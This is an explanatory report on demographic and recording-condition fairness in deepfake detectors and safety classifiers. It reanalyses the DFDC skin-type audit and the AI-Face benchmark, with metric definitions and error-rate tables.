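# Do Synthetic Media Detectors and AI Safety Classifiers Work Across Skin Tones, Languages and Recording Conditions?

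## How detectors and safety classifiers decide, and what it means for them to transfer

Synthetic media are images, video, speech and text that software has generated or altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a picture or recording in which software has invented a person or changed what a real person appears to do or say. A detector is a program that estimates how likely a file is to be synthetic. Safety classifiers work on the same principle, but they estimate how likely a piece of text or media is to be harmful. Social media companies use them to check posts. AI companies use them to check the inputs and outputs of language models, and classifiers used this way are called guard models.

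Developers have mostly built and tested these systems on English text, good recordings and a narrow range of faces. A system *transfers* to another population, language or recording condition if its error rates stay roughly the same there. Whether a system seems to transfer can depend heavily on which error rate is measured, because one can stay about the same while another gets much worse.

### From labelled examples to a flag

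Developers build a detector from a large set of labeled examples, with genuine photographs marked "real" and generated ones marked "fake". The detector is usually a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. It turns each example into a score, often between 0 and 1. Training software compares the score with the label, adjusts the numbers to bring the score a little closer to the right answer, and repeats this over the whole set many times.

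No one specifies which features a detector should use, so it relies on whatever separates the real images from the generated ones in its training data. That may be a trace left by image generators or an accident of how the images were collected. For example, if all the fakes show landscapes and all the real photographs show people, the detector can separate them by subject. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such shortcuts in *REALIS*, a dataset of 1.43 million real and generated images, by basing the prompt for each generated image on a real photograph, so that both groups show similar things.

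Safety classifiers are built in much the same way, except that the labels are human opinions. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) examines toxicity classifiers that rate comments for rudeness or disrespect that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Accidents of data collection affect these classifiers too. Earlier toxicity models learned to associate words such as "gay" and "muslim" with toxicity because those words name groups that people often attack online.

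Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn scores into decisions, and the system then flags every item that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. Many researchers use 0.5, though that number is arbitrary. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested deepfake detectors on a million smartphone photographs. Some detectors appeared to raise no false alarms at 0.5, but they flagged more than half of the real photographs once the researchers refitted the thresholds to modern content.

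### Counting the errors

From here on, "positive" means flagged as fake by a detector or as unsafe by a safety classifier. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine or harmless items that a system flags. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of fake or harmful items that it flags.

The literature doesn't use "false positive" and "false negative" consistently. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) uses "false negative" for a genuine video that a detector calls fake. Some speech researchers design their systems to give high scores to genuine voices, and call it a "false rejection" when the system rejects a real speaker. Both errors are false positives in the sense used here.

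The two rates describe one system at one threshold. Researchers usually want a single number for comparing systems, and they can choose from several.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item. At 100% every fake outranks every genuine item, and at 50% the scores are no better than a coin toss. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but anyone using a detector has to work with one. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) set thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine items. At those thresholds, its image detector caught 58% of a collection of fakes from the wild, and its video detector caught 24%. The paper notes that detection can remain weak at such thresholds even when AUC is high.

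The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine items wrongly flagged equals the share of fakes missed. A lower EER is better. Finding this threshold requires knowing which test items are fake, and a bank trying to work out whether a caller's voice is real doesn't have that information for its calls.

The F1 score combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with the detection rate:

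F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

This formula doesn't count genuine items that the system correctly leaves alone. A useless program that flags everything therefore scores 0.67 on a test set that is half fake, and 0.86 on one with three fakes for every genuine item, which is roughly the mix in the large collection of faces in *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024).

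Finally there is the equalized-odds gap, which compares groups of people. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, write it as the larger of two differences:

gap = max(highest detection rate − lowest detection rate, highest false-positive rate − lowest false-positive rate)

where "highest" and "lowest" run over the groups. Zero means that every group gets the same two rates, though a detector that flags every image also achieves zero. The gap has no direction, either. A value of 8 percentage points could mean that the detector wrongly accuses dark-skinned people more often, or light-skinned people, or that it misses more fakes of one group than of another. One has to go back to the separate rates to find out.

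### Two groups, one threshold

A detector can have an excellent AUC for every group and still work badly for one of them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector scores items on an open-ended scale. In Group A, scores for genuine items follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for fakes follow the same curve with mean 3. The developers set the threshold at 2. About 2.3% of genuine items and 84% of fakes score above it.

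If all of Group B's items score one point higher for a reason unrelated to fakery, such as noisier cameras, its genuine items centre on 1 and its fakes on 4, but the threshold is still 2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine items wrongly flagged | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Fakes caught | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| AUC | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| EER | 6.7% | 6.7% |

A genuine person in Group B is about seven times as likely to be falsely accused. AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on how fakes rank against genuine items *within* the group, and adding one point to every score in the group doesn't affect that ranking. EER doesn't change either, because its threshold rises with the scores. The equalized-odds gap does show the problem, at 13.6 points. So does a measure that Borkan and colleagues propose, which ranks one group's genuine items against everyone else's fakes. Ranking Group B's genuine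 items against Group A's fakes gives an AUC of only 92%.

Real detectors do this too, sometimes much more severely. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, took a fake-speech detector with an EER of 0.21% on a standard test set and ran it with the same threshold on 31,779 clips from a different collection. It rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech, even though its EER on the new collection was 11.2%, which looks mediocre but usable. They also prove that no correction that preserves the order of the scores can change the EER. They recommend reporting the errors at a threshold carried over from the original setting alongside the EER.

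In the invented example, raising Group B's threshold to 3 makes both of its rates match Group A's exactly. But this requires knowing which group each item belongs to, and the match is exact only because the detector separates fakes from genuine items equally well in both groups. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) reports a case where adjusting thresholds worked less well, a fake-speech detector with different error rates for men and women. The adjustment nearly eliminated the difference in false alarms, but the EER gap stayed at 1.3 percentage points and the system caught fewer fakes.

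### When fakes are rare

Even a low false-positive rate can make most of a detector's flags wrong, because in most places where people would use a detector, nearly everything is genuine. If 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, a detector that catches 90 of them and has a false-positive rate of 2% also flags 198 of the 9,900 genuine videos, so only 31% of its 288 flags are correct. If the false-positive rate for another group is 8%, the detector still catches 90 fakes but flags 792 genuine videos, and only 10% of its flags are correct.

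A laboratory test can easily miss this. On a test set that is half fake, the same two detectors would have F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.91, which most readers would consider about equal. With 1% fakes, the scores would be 0.46 and 0.18. Precision and F1 figures from a balanced test set are therefore poor guides to how often a flag will be correct in use. The false-positive and detection rates do stay the same when the proportion of fakes changes, provided that the genuine items and the fakes are of the same kind as before.

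### Three reasons for failure

The inputs a detector or classifier receives in use often differ in kind from its training data. Statisticians call any such difference a *distribution shift*, and three types matter here because they need different remedies.

Sometimes the inputs look different from the training data but the right answers haven't changed, which is called covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a program that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labelled a cat. The same problem arises when a detector trained on studio video is given footage from a cheap phone, or when a detector is given speech in a language with sounds it has never processed. The natural remedy is more varied training material.

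In other cases the same input deserves a different label, which is known as concept shift. For example, a nickname for an ethnic group may be harmless in one country and a slur in the country next door, and a classifier given only the text can't be right in both. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. More examples with the old labels won't help. Someone who knows the second country has to supply new labels, and the classifier needs data on where each post comes from. This is mostly a problem for safety classifiers, because a fabricated video is fabricated in every country, although whether it does any harm may well depend on the country.

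A model may also do worse on a group because the group was too rare in training. Training reduces the average error, and a group that supplies 1% of the examples barely affects that average. If the model gets 20% of that group wrong, this adds just 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses the term "demographic shift" for cases where the group is more common in use than it was in training. Ezeakunne and colleagues sort the AI-Face training images into six groups by gender and skin tone, and the largest is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. Developers can collect more examples of the small group, or give the existing ones more weight.

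A bad result for some group doesn't show which of these caused it, and they often occur together. Group B's extra point could come from unfamiliar cameras or simply from rarity. Retraining with more of the group's material would help identify the cause, as would asking local people to recheck the labels. If they agree with the classifier where it differs from the original labels, at least some of its apparent errors were labeling mistakes.

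### Grading skin tone

To compare error rates across skin tones, researchers first have to sort people by skin tone, and this is harder than it sounds.

The Fitzpatrick scale is the older of the two common scales. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to predict how skin responds to ultraviolet light. Type I always burns and never tans, and Type VI never burns. The scale began with four types, and Fitzpatrick later added V and VI to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Hazirbas and colleagues point out that three of the six types describe white skin, two brown skin and only one black skin. The scale also doesn't strictly measure colour, because a person's type depends on hair, eyes and history of sunburn, none of which a stranger can judge confidently from a video frame.

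The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the other scale, the Monk scale, which Google released in 2022. It has ten tones, each with a colour sample, and was intended for computer vision. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, a Google study that Monk co-wrote, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) had paid annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana use the scale to rate photographs of 19 people. Annotators within each country agreed closely, and the median of all their ratings came within one tone of Monk's own label for all but one person. But ratings differed systematically between countries. In a smaller trial with professional photographers, those in India tended to place one person between tones 3 and 5, while those in the United States tended to place the same person between 5 and 7. Monk's label was 6. They recommend ten raters for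 difficult images, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual total of three.

How do ratings compare with actual skin? Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, measured volunteers with a colorimeter, a device that records skin colour under standard light, and asked 1,747 of them to rate themselves. Fitzpatrick ratings followed the measurements poorly. Measured colour and race together accounted for about 30% of the variation in them; a similar model, which also included viewing conditions, accounted for 57% on the Monk scale. The Monk colours had a weakness of their own, in that the lighter samples were a bad match for the people who chose them. (Cook and colleagues were proposing a rival scale, so they had some interest in finding faults, but the colorimeter readings don't depend on that.)

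When 1,523 people rated photographs of others, they placed Black subjects about two Monk tones darker than White subjects with the same measured skin lightness. Raters of every race did this, so a skin tone label from a human rater partly reflects the subject's race.

Software that matches the pixels of a face to the nearest Monk colour avoids that bias but introduces another. In the same study, one camera made faces look two or three Monk tones darker than another did. Human raters largely corrected for this, and their ratings shifted by about a quarter of a tone. Pixel matching does not correct for it, and gave inaccurate tones even when Schumann and colleagues cropped the skin by hand, so they advise against it. Lin and colleagues nevertheless used a version of this method to label the AI-Face images, which is understandable because they had more than a million and a half faces to label.

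Researchers often merge the grades into light, medium and dark. On the Fitzpatrick scale "dark" usually means types V and VI, and in AI-Face it means Monk tones 7 to 10, so two studies of "dark skin" may cover different groups of people. Ezeakunne and colleagues also mislabel AI-Face's ten Monk tones as "Fitzpatrick scales 1–10", although the Fitzpatrick scale has only six types.

### What counts as a low-resource language

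A low-resource language is, loosely, one with little digital text or speech for training a model. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of work on Nigerian languages, counts over 90% of the world's roughly 7,170 languages as low-resource, but there is no agreed definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found that they based the label on money and politics, the supply of speakers and experts, data and software, and how much say a community has over the technology. A shortage of *labelled* data was the most common criterion, at about 40%.

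The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. Researchers class Quechua as low-resource, though millions of people speak it. The usual criteria concern language technology in general, so a language can have plenty of text for training a translation system but almost no examples of threats or slurs labeled by people who speak it. For a safety classifier, the shortage of labeled examples matters more. Studies also define "low-resource" differently, so a finding of worse performance in low-resource languages is hard to interpret without knowing which languages the study included and why.

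### What compression removes

Recording conditions vary, and nearly every file online goes through lossy compression, which makes the file smaller by permanently discarding information.

JPEG, the common format for photographs, separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at lower resolution, because eyes are less sensitive to fine detail in colour. It then cuts the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very finely striped. Most of the loss comes when the software divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds to a whole number. With a step of 16, a strength of 37 becomes 2, which turns back into 32 when someone opens the file. A strength of 7 becomes 0, so that pattern disappears. The steps are generally larger for the fine patterns, so fine detail is lost first.

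Video formats do something similar and also store many frames only as changes from their neighbours. Audio formats drop sounds that louder ones would mask. A traditional telephone line carries hardly anything above about 3,400 hertz, although speech extends well beyond that. Messaging apps often compress a file again when someone forwards it, so the losses add up.

Compression is designed to discard fine detail that people barely notice, but the traces that generators leave often lie in that detail. Lin and colleagues found that compression, blurring and similar processing "wash out forensic traces". Losing these traces can cause detectors to miss fakes. Compression also adds marks of its own, such as faint edges between blocks and unnaturally smooth patches, which a detector can mistake for signs of fakery. When Gushchin and colleagues put images through chains of compression, resizing and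 other processing, even mild treatment sharply reduced performance, mainly because detectors flagged more real photographs as fake.

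## The winners of Facebook's deepfake detection contest, scored again by skin type

In December 2019 Facebook and several partners, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, opened the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public contest to build deepfake detectors. In 2021 Hazirbas and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, checked whether the five best entries worked equally well on all skin types. They concluded that all five worked better on lighter skin, and researchers still cite this as evidence about deepfake detectors in general. But the evidence covers only five programs from 2020 and the face swaps of that time, and even for those programs it is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

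### The contest

Facebook paid 3,426 people to talk on camera in ordinary surroundings, and made fakes by swapping their faces. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that contestants could train on 119,154 ten-second clips, of which 100,000 were fake. The organisers then tested the entries of 2,114 teams on 10,000 hidden clips, half of them fake. Half of the hidden clips came from the internet, and the rest showed 260 of the paid participants, none of whom appeared in the training clips.

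The organisers ranked entries by their average log-loss over all videos, where lower is better. A detector gives each video a probability of being fake, and its log-loss on that video is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer. If a video is fake, a detector that gives it a 90% chance of being fake scores 0.11, one that gives 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives 1% scores 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good answers.

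Selim Seferbekov, a computer vision engineer living in Belarus according to Biometric Update, won the contest. His entry scored 0.198 on the clips of paid participants but 0.661 on the internet clips, barely better than answering 50% every time. Third-placed NTechLab scored 0.704 on the internet clips, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Hazirbas and colleagues had skin type labels only for the paid participants, so their results cover the half of the test on which the detectors did much better.

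### Log-loss by skin type

The labels came from Casual Conversations, a dataset of 45,186 videos that reuses footage Facebook AI had recorded for the contest. It shows 3,011 people in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond. Participants gave their own age and gender, and eight raters judged each person's Fitzpatrick skin type. An unsure rater's vote counted half, and the type with the most votes became the label.

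Hazirbas and colleagues matched 4,945 of the test clips to these labels and scored each entry separately on each skin type. These are the log-losses, with Type I the lightest skin and the entries in the order they finished:

| Entry | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.147 | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.265 |
| WM | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
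| NTechLab | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.209 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.143 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.209 |
| The Medics | 0.164 | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

All five did worse on Type VI than on Type I. Four did worst on Type VI, and the fifth, The Medics, did worst on Type III. But log-loss doesn't rise steadily as skin gets darker. All five did better on Type IV than on Types II and III. The winner did practically as well on Type IV as on Type I, and NTechLab did best on Type IV. The Medics did slightly better on Type V than on Type II.

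Poor lighting doesn't seem to explain the Type VI results. Annotators also marked which videos were recorded in dim light, and four of the five entries had a slightly lower log-loss on those.

### Weighted precision

Because fakes are so rare in real use, the contest organisers proposed a second measure in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019), which counts every wrongly flagged genuine video many times over:

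weighted precision = fakes caught / (fakes caught + α × genuine videos flagged)

Here α is how many times higher the ratio of genuine videos to fakes is in real use than in the test. The result is often tiny, so researchers report its logarithm, where zero is perfect and more negative numbers are worse.

Hazirbas and colleagues don't report their value of α, but their numbers are consistent with α = 100 and natural logarithms. Under those assumptions, if about one video in a hundred were fake, 24% of the winner's flags would be correct on Type I (a score of −1.43) and fewer than 5% on Type VI (−3.10).

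This is the best evidence for their conclusion, because every entry has its worst weighted precision on Type VI and its second worst on Type V. But weighted precision, like ordinary precision, also depends on the mix of genuine and fake clips, which may differ between skin types, and the paper doesn't give the mix for each type.

### Genuine videos that the entries called fake

Hazirbas and colleagues also give a skin-type breakdown of the genuine videos that each entry labelled fake, which they call "false negatives". The winner made 246 of these errors, and 47.6% of them involved people with skin of Types V and VI, who were about a third of the participants. For the other entries, the share ranged from 42% to 50%. The percentages add up to 100% across the six skin types, so they are shares of the errors rather than error rates, although the caption describes them as normalised by the number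 of examples.

The comparison with "a third" is only suggestive, because that figure describes all 3,011 participants, while the errors come from clips of 260 of them. If Types V and VI made up 47.6% of the matched genuine clips, the winner would have wrongly flagged their clips no more often than anyone else's. Even the share for the full dataset depends on whether one counts participants or hours of speech. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*, transcribed the same videos, and Types V and VI supplied 36% of the hours of speech.

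Some of the missing information can be worked out from the two sets of results. The winner wrongly flagged 67 genuine clips of people with Type VI skin. If α is 100, its weighted precision for that group implies that it caught about 317 fakes of people with Type VI skin. The same calculation for every skin type suggests that fakes of people with Type V or VI skin made up about 30% of all the fakes it caught. The estimates for the other four entries are between 29% and 31%.

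If the genuine clips had the same mix of skin types as the fakes, the winner's false-positive rate was about twice as high for Types V and VI as for the four lighter types. For the other entries, the ratio would be between 1.6 and 2.3, though nobody has measured any of these ratios directly. The assumption about the mix is plausible because Dolhansky and colleagues write that they balanced gender and "appearance" across all sets and videos. However, as *The Effectiveness of Temporal Dependency in Deepfake Video Detection* (2022) points out, they don't explain how they balanced appearance.

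### How much the numbers can support

Some of these results depend on a few clips. The winner wrongly flagged five genuine clips of people with Type I skin and ten of people with Type IV. WM's excellent weighted precision on Type I reflects only two errors.

The number of people matters even more than the number of clips. The 4,945 clips show 260 people, about 19 clips each, so if something about one person's face or camera confuses a detector, it may do so in many clips. Type I accounts for 4% of the speech in the full dataset and about 7% of the fakes that the winner caught, so perhaps 10 to 20 of the 260 people had Type I skin. Replacing a few of them with other volunteers could have changed the results for that group considerably.

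Hazirbas and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which differences are larger than chance would produce. Liu and colleagues, including Hazirbas, calculated them for speech recognition on the same dataset. They drew 1,000 random sets of participants, allowing repeats within each set, and recalculated the error rates for each one to see how much the gaps between skin types varied. The same method would work for the deepfake results.

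Only 38 genuine clips were misclassified as fake by all five entries, and 19 of those (half) showed people with Type V or VI skin. With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 35% to 65%, so the true share could be only slightly more than a third. The interval would be wider if some people appear in more than one clip.

Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that all the methods have a large bias towards lighter skin, "since they mostly fail on darker-skinned subjects". "Mostly" is too strong, because types V and VI account for more than half of the wrongly flagged genuine clips for only one entry, Eighteen Years Old, and only just (71 of 141). They also write that the winners struggle to identify *fake* videos of people with darker skin, but their tables don't report how many fakes the entries missed in each group, and weighted precision mainly reflects false alarms.

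In this test, the five detectors probably labeled real videos of dark-skinned people as fake more often than those of light-skinned people, perhaps about twice as often. Facebook filmed all the participants in five American cities with high-resolution cameras, so the result may not hold for people in other countries or for footage from cheap phones.

### Do other audits agree?

IQT Labs, part of the American investment firm In-Q-Tel, had two of the same winners tested again. Brennen and Ashley, in *AI Assurance*, describe how staff labelled a small set of early contest videos by race, and a law firm, BNH.AI, compared the error rates. Hall and Burt (2022), in *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, give results that match those for NTechLab's entry. That entry wrongly flagged no genuine videos of Black people, but missed fakes of them 3.5 times as often as fakes of white people. It wrongly flagged genuine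 videos of East Asian people 6.4 times as often as those of white people, though the other ratios in the table imply that the rate for white people was only about 0.5%. For Black people, the problem in this small test was missed fakes, not the false accusations that Hazirbas and colleagues reported.

Trinh and Liu (2021), in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, tested three other detectors on far more faces. They took photographs labelled Caucasian, African, Asian or Indian, and made fakes by blending the faces of people of the same race and gender. (Race and skin tone are of course different things, so this can't directly confirm a result by Fitzpatrick type.) They trained two of the detectors twice, once on a standard dataset of deepfake videos called FaceForensics++ and once with extra blended faces added. For one of these, Xception, the change in training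 data largely reversed the bias:

| Xception | False-positive rate, African | False-positive rate, Caucasian | Detection rate, African | Detection rate, Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 38.4% | 27.4% | 78.3% | 68.7% |
| With blended faces | 9.9% | 8.8% | 87.3% | 90.7% |

After standard training, Xception was more likely to label African faces as fake, whether they were real or fake. Group B in the earlier invented example had the same problem, and again it didn't show in the AUC, which was 80.3% for African faces and 79.3% for Caucasian ones. With blended faces in the training data, the difference in how often the detector labeled real faces as fake almost disappeared, but it missed more of the African fakes.

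All three detectors trained with blended faces wrongly flagged real faces of Asian women as fake most often, at rates of 19% to 26%, compared with 7% to 12% for Caucasian men. They missed fakes of African men most often. Trinh and Liu suspect that the way the blended training images were made caused these errors. Most of the Asian women's faces in them had been pasted onto people of another race or gender, so a detector could have learned to associate Asian features with being fake. The researchers didn't test this by retraining on better-matched blends. The scarcity of Asian faces alone is a poor explanation, because Indian faces were also scarce in FaceForensics++ and Xception had its lowest error rate on them.

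The best-known number in their paper is a difference of up to 10.7 percentage points in error rate between groups. It comes from Xception with standard training, which had its lowest error rate on African women (20.6%) and its highest on Caucasian women (31.3%).

Another 2021 audit, *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, used fakes collected from the internet. The CapsuleForensics detector scored 72% on Caucasian faces, 74% on Black faces and notably lower on Asian faces. That fits Trinh and Liu's finding about Asian women better than it fits a simple decline in scores from light skin to dark.

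Xu, Terhörst and colleagues took a broader approach in *Analyzing Fairness in Deepfake Detection With Massively Annotated Databases* (2022). They used software to label five deepfake datasets for 47 attributes, including gender, ethnicity, hair and accessories, and then examined three detectors. For each attribute they calculated

relative performance = 1 − (error rate with the attribute / error rate without it)

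and subtracted the same quantity for a control group, to correct for the unbalanced data. If people with glasses had twice the error rate of people without, for example, the relative performance before correction would be −1. Xu and colleagues found strong biases for many attributes, including some that have nothing to do with ethnicity. This supports the general claim that detectors treat different faces differently. It doesn't confirm the Fitzpatrick result, because their main findings don't include a ranking by skin type, and the labels themselves come from a classifier that can make mistakes.

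In *Bias-Free?*, Panda, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on images from newer generators and found no systematic bias by ethnicity, gender or age. They used different detectors and fakes from the earlier audits, so their result doesn't refute those audits, but it makes it risky to assume that a bias from 2020 still exists.

Brown and Russell (2026) also overstate older results in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*. They cite Trinh and Liu, Hazirbas and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues together for the statement that accuracy may vary "by over 40%" between demographic groups. Trinh and Liu's largest difference was 10.7 points, and Hazirbas and colleagues didn't report the detectors' accuracy by skin type.

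## The AI-Face benchmark: skin-tone gaps, their direction and attempts to close them

The audit of Facebook's contest covered only 260 people and one kind of fake. Lin and colleagues' much larger AI-Face dataset combines 1,245,660 fake and 400,885 real face images from public collections. The fakes come from 37 generation methods. Some are frames from face-swap videos, including the contest's, and the rest come from standalone image generators, including diffusion models, the technology behind tools such as Midjourney. The real faces include portraits from the film database IMDb and from Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues found some wide skin-tone gaps, most of which run in the opposite direction to the one the contest audit reported.

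### Twelve detectors with similar AUCs

Lin and colleagues trained 12 detectors on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest, about 329,000. Xception, EfficientNet-B4 and ViT-B/16 are general image classifiers retrained to spot fakes. Six others were designed for the task. The last three in the table, whose names end in FDD, were trained to reduce differences between groups. "Light" means Monk tones 1 to 3, "medium" 4 to 6 and "dark" 7 to 10. The skin-tone gap is the equalized-odds gap between these three groups, in percentage points.

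| Detector | AUC | Skin-tone gap | False-positive rate, light | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 98.6% | 8.8 | 18.4% | 14.7% | 9.5% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 98.6% | 8.3 | 21.3% | 17.2% | 25.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.7% | 6.3 | 21.7% | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| F3Net | 98.7% | 19.9 | 30.7% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| SPSL | 98.7% | 8.1 | 19.5% | 14.8% | 11.4% |
| SRM | 97.9% | 10.0 | 22.3% | 17.5% | 12.3% |
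| UCF | 98.1% | 17.3 | 26.2% | 16.0% | 8.9% |
| UnivFD | 98.2% | 2.6 | 20.1% | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| CORE | 98.6% | 10.8 | 21.5% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| DAW-FDD | 97.8% | 14.1 | 26.9% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| DAG-FDD | 98.8% | 6.6 | 20.8% | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| PG-FDD | 99.2% | 6.5 | 15.3% | 12.1% | 8.8% |

These detectors have nearly the same AUC, but their skin-tone gaps range from 2.6 to 19.9 points. F3Net is a real example of the problem illustrated by the hypothetical Groups A and B. Its AUC is 98.5% for light faces and 98.8% for dark ones, but it wrongly flags genuine light faces nearly three times as often as genuine dark ones.

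Eleven of the 12 detectors were most likely to flag real faces as fake when the faces were light. Eleven also missed the largest share of fakes among dark faces, though each detector's detection rates for the three skin tones were within three percentage points of each other. Most of these detectors were therefore less likely to wrongly flag dark-skinned people than light-skinned people, but protected them slightly less well against fakes. UnivFD's small gap comes from missed fakes. EfficientNet-B4 had its highest rates of both false flags and missed fakes on dark faces.

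### Why light faces did worst

The paper's appendix shows that ten of the 12 detectors had their highest false-positive rate (FPR) on light-skinned women, out of six combinations of gender and skin tone. A chart caption seems to contradict this, because it describes a dashed line as "the lowest FPR on Female-Light (F-L) subgroup". The line probably marks the lowest rate that any detector achieved for those women, which was PG-FDD's 16.9%.

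Ezeakunne and colleagues, who use the same benchmark, get the direction of the skin-tone gap wrong. They write that dark-skinned women and men have the most false positives, and cite a rate of 22.8% for DAG-FDD. In the AI-Face appendix, that is DAG-FDD's rate for light-skinned women. Its rate for dark-skinned men is 10.6%, the lowest of the six groups.

Lin and colleagues suggest that detectors do badly on light faces because the dataset has few of them. Tones 1 to 3 make up 0.97% of it, while tones 5 and 6 make up two thirds. Judging by the percentages in the appendix, the test set has about 713 genuine light faces, and F3Net flagged 219 of them as fake. That sample is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a 20-point gap, but not for UnivFD's 2.5-point difference in false positives.

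Rarity can't be the whole story, however. Medium faces are by far the most common, and every detector except EfficientNet-B4 flagged genuine medium faces more often than genuine dark ones. The mix of real and fake images may explain this. It isn't given by skin tone, but one can work it out from

accuracy = share of fakes × detection rate + share of real faces × (1 − false-positive rate)

This gives the same result for both Xception and F3Net, with fakes making up about 78% of the light and medium test images but only 70% of the dark ones. If the training images have the same mix, a detector could have learned that a dark face is somewhat more likely to be real. Another of the paper's experiments makes this plausible, because the false-positive rate fell for all 12 detectors when Lin and colleagues changed the training mix from ten fakes per real image to ten real images per fake.

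Age also differs between the groups. All the detectors except EfficientNet-B4 and UnivFD flagged genuine children more than any other age group, and DAW-FDD and UCF flagged more than half of them. Ezeakunne and colleagues report that children and people under 25 make up 44% of the light-skinned women in AI-Face, but under 10% of the dark-skinned men. Suppose that F3Net's errors depended only on age. Given those age mixes, it would wrongly flag about 18% of the light-skinned women and 13% of the dark-skinned men. The actual rates are 31% and 9%, so age might account for roughly a quarter of that difference. (This is a rough estimate, because the age mixes include fake faces as well as real ones.)

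### What the skin-tone labels measure

The skin-tone labels are another reason for caution. Software located the face in each image, masked out the eyes and mouth, and grouped the remaining pixels into three clusters by colour. It then assigned the Monk tone closest to the average colour of the largest cluster. Cook and colleagues found that labels of this kind change depending on the camera.

It is odd that such a method found so few light faces. One of the source collections is FaceForensics++, which *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (Ding, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of a dataset with too many Caucasian faces. The software probably assigned most white people in AI-Face to the medium group. If so, the "light" group may consist largely of pale people photographed in bright light, or of overexposed pictures, and some of the faces in the "dark" group may be in shadow.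 A detector that wrongly treats the smooth, washed-out skin in an overexposed photograph as a sign of fakery would then seem biased against light-skinned people.

Lin and colleagues had three people check samples of the labels, but only for gender and age. Having human raters grade the skin tone of the 713 genuine light faces and a sample of the others would take little work and would show how much of the gap remains with their labels.

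Studies that label people by race have found the opposite pattern. *FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary Xception detector wrongly flagged Black women more than three times as often as white men. Trinh and Liu's Xception, trained on FaceForensics++, also flagged African faces more often than Caucasian ones. In AI-Face, the same type of network flagged dark-skinned men least often. The bias evidently depends on the training images rather than the network's design, and perhaps also on whether "dark" refers to the person or to how the skin appears in the image.

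### Real faces from seven countries

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the detectors work on unfamiliar material by running them on Casual Conversations v2, the successor to the dataset used in the contest audit. Meta recorded version 2 in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, Vietnam and the United States, and all its faces are real.

The paper compares accuracy on this dataset with accuracy on AI-Face, and every detector seems to get worse, by between 2 and 26 points. But the comparison is misleading. Three quarters of the AI-Face images are fakes, and the detectors catch nearly all of them, which raises their accuracy. With only real faces to judge, accuracy is simply 100% minus the false-positive rate. Comparing false-positive rates on both datasets gives a different picture:

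| Detector | False-positive rate, AI-Face | False-positive rate, Casual Conversations v2 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 13.0% | 13.5% | +0.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 20.1% | 17.0% | −3.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.4% | 18.5% | +2.1 |
| F3Net | 14.7% | 12.1% | −2.5 |
| SPSL | 13.7% | 20.0% | +6.3 |
| SRM | 15.7% | 20.2% | +4.5 |
| UCF | 13.6% | 7.0% | −6.7 |
| UnivFD | 18.6% | 32.0% | +13.5 |
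| CORE | 13.4% | 16.7% | +3.3 |
| DAW-FDD | 16.7% | 15.3% | −1.4 |
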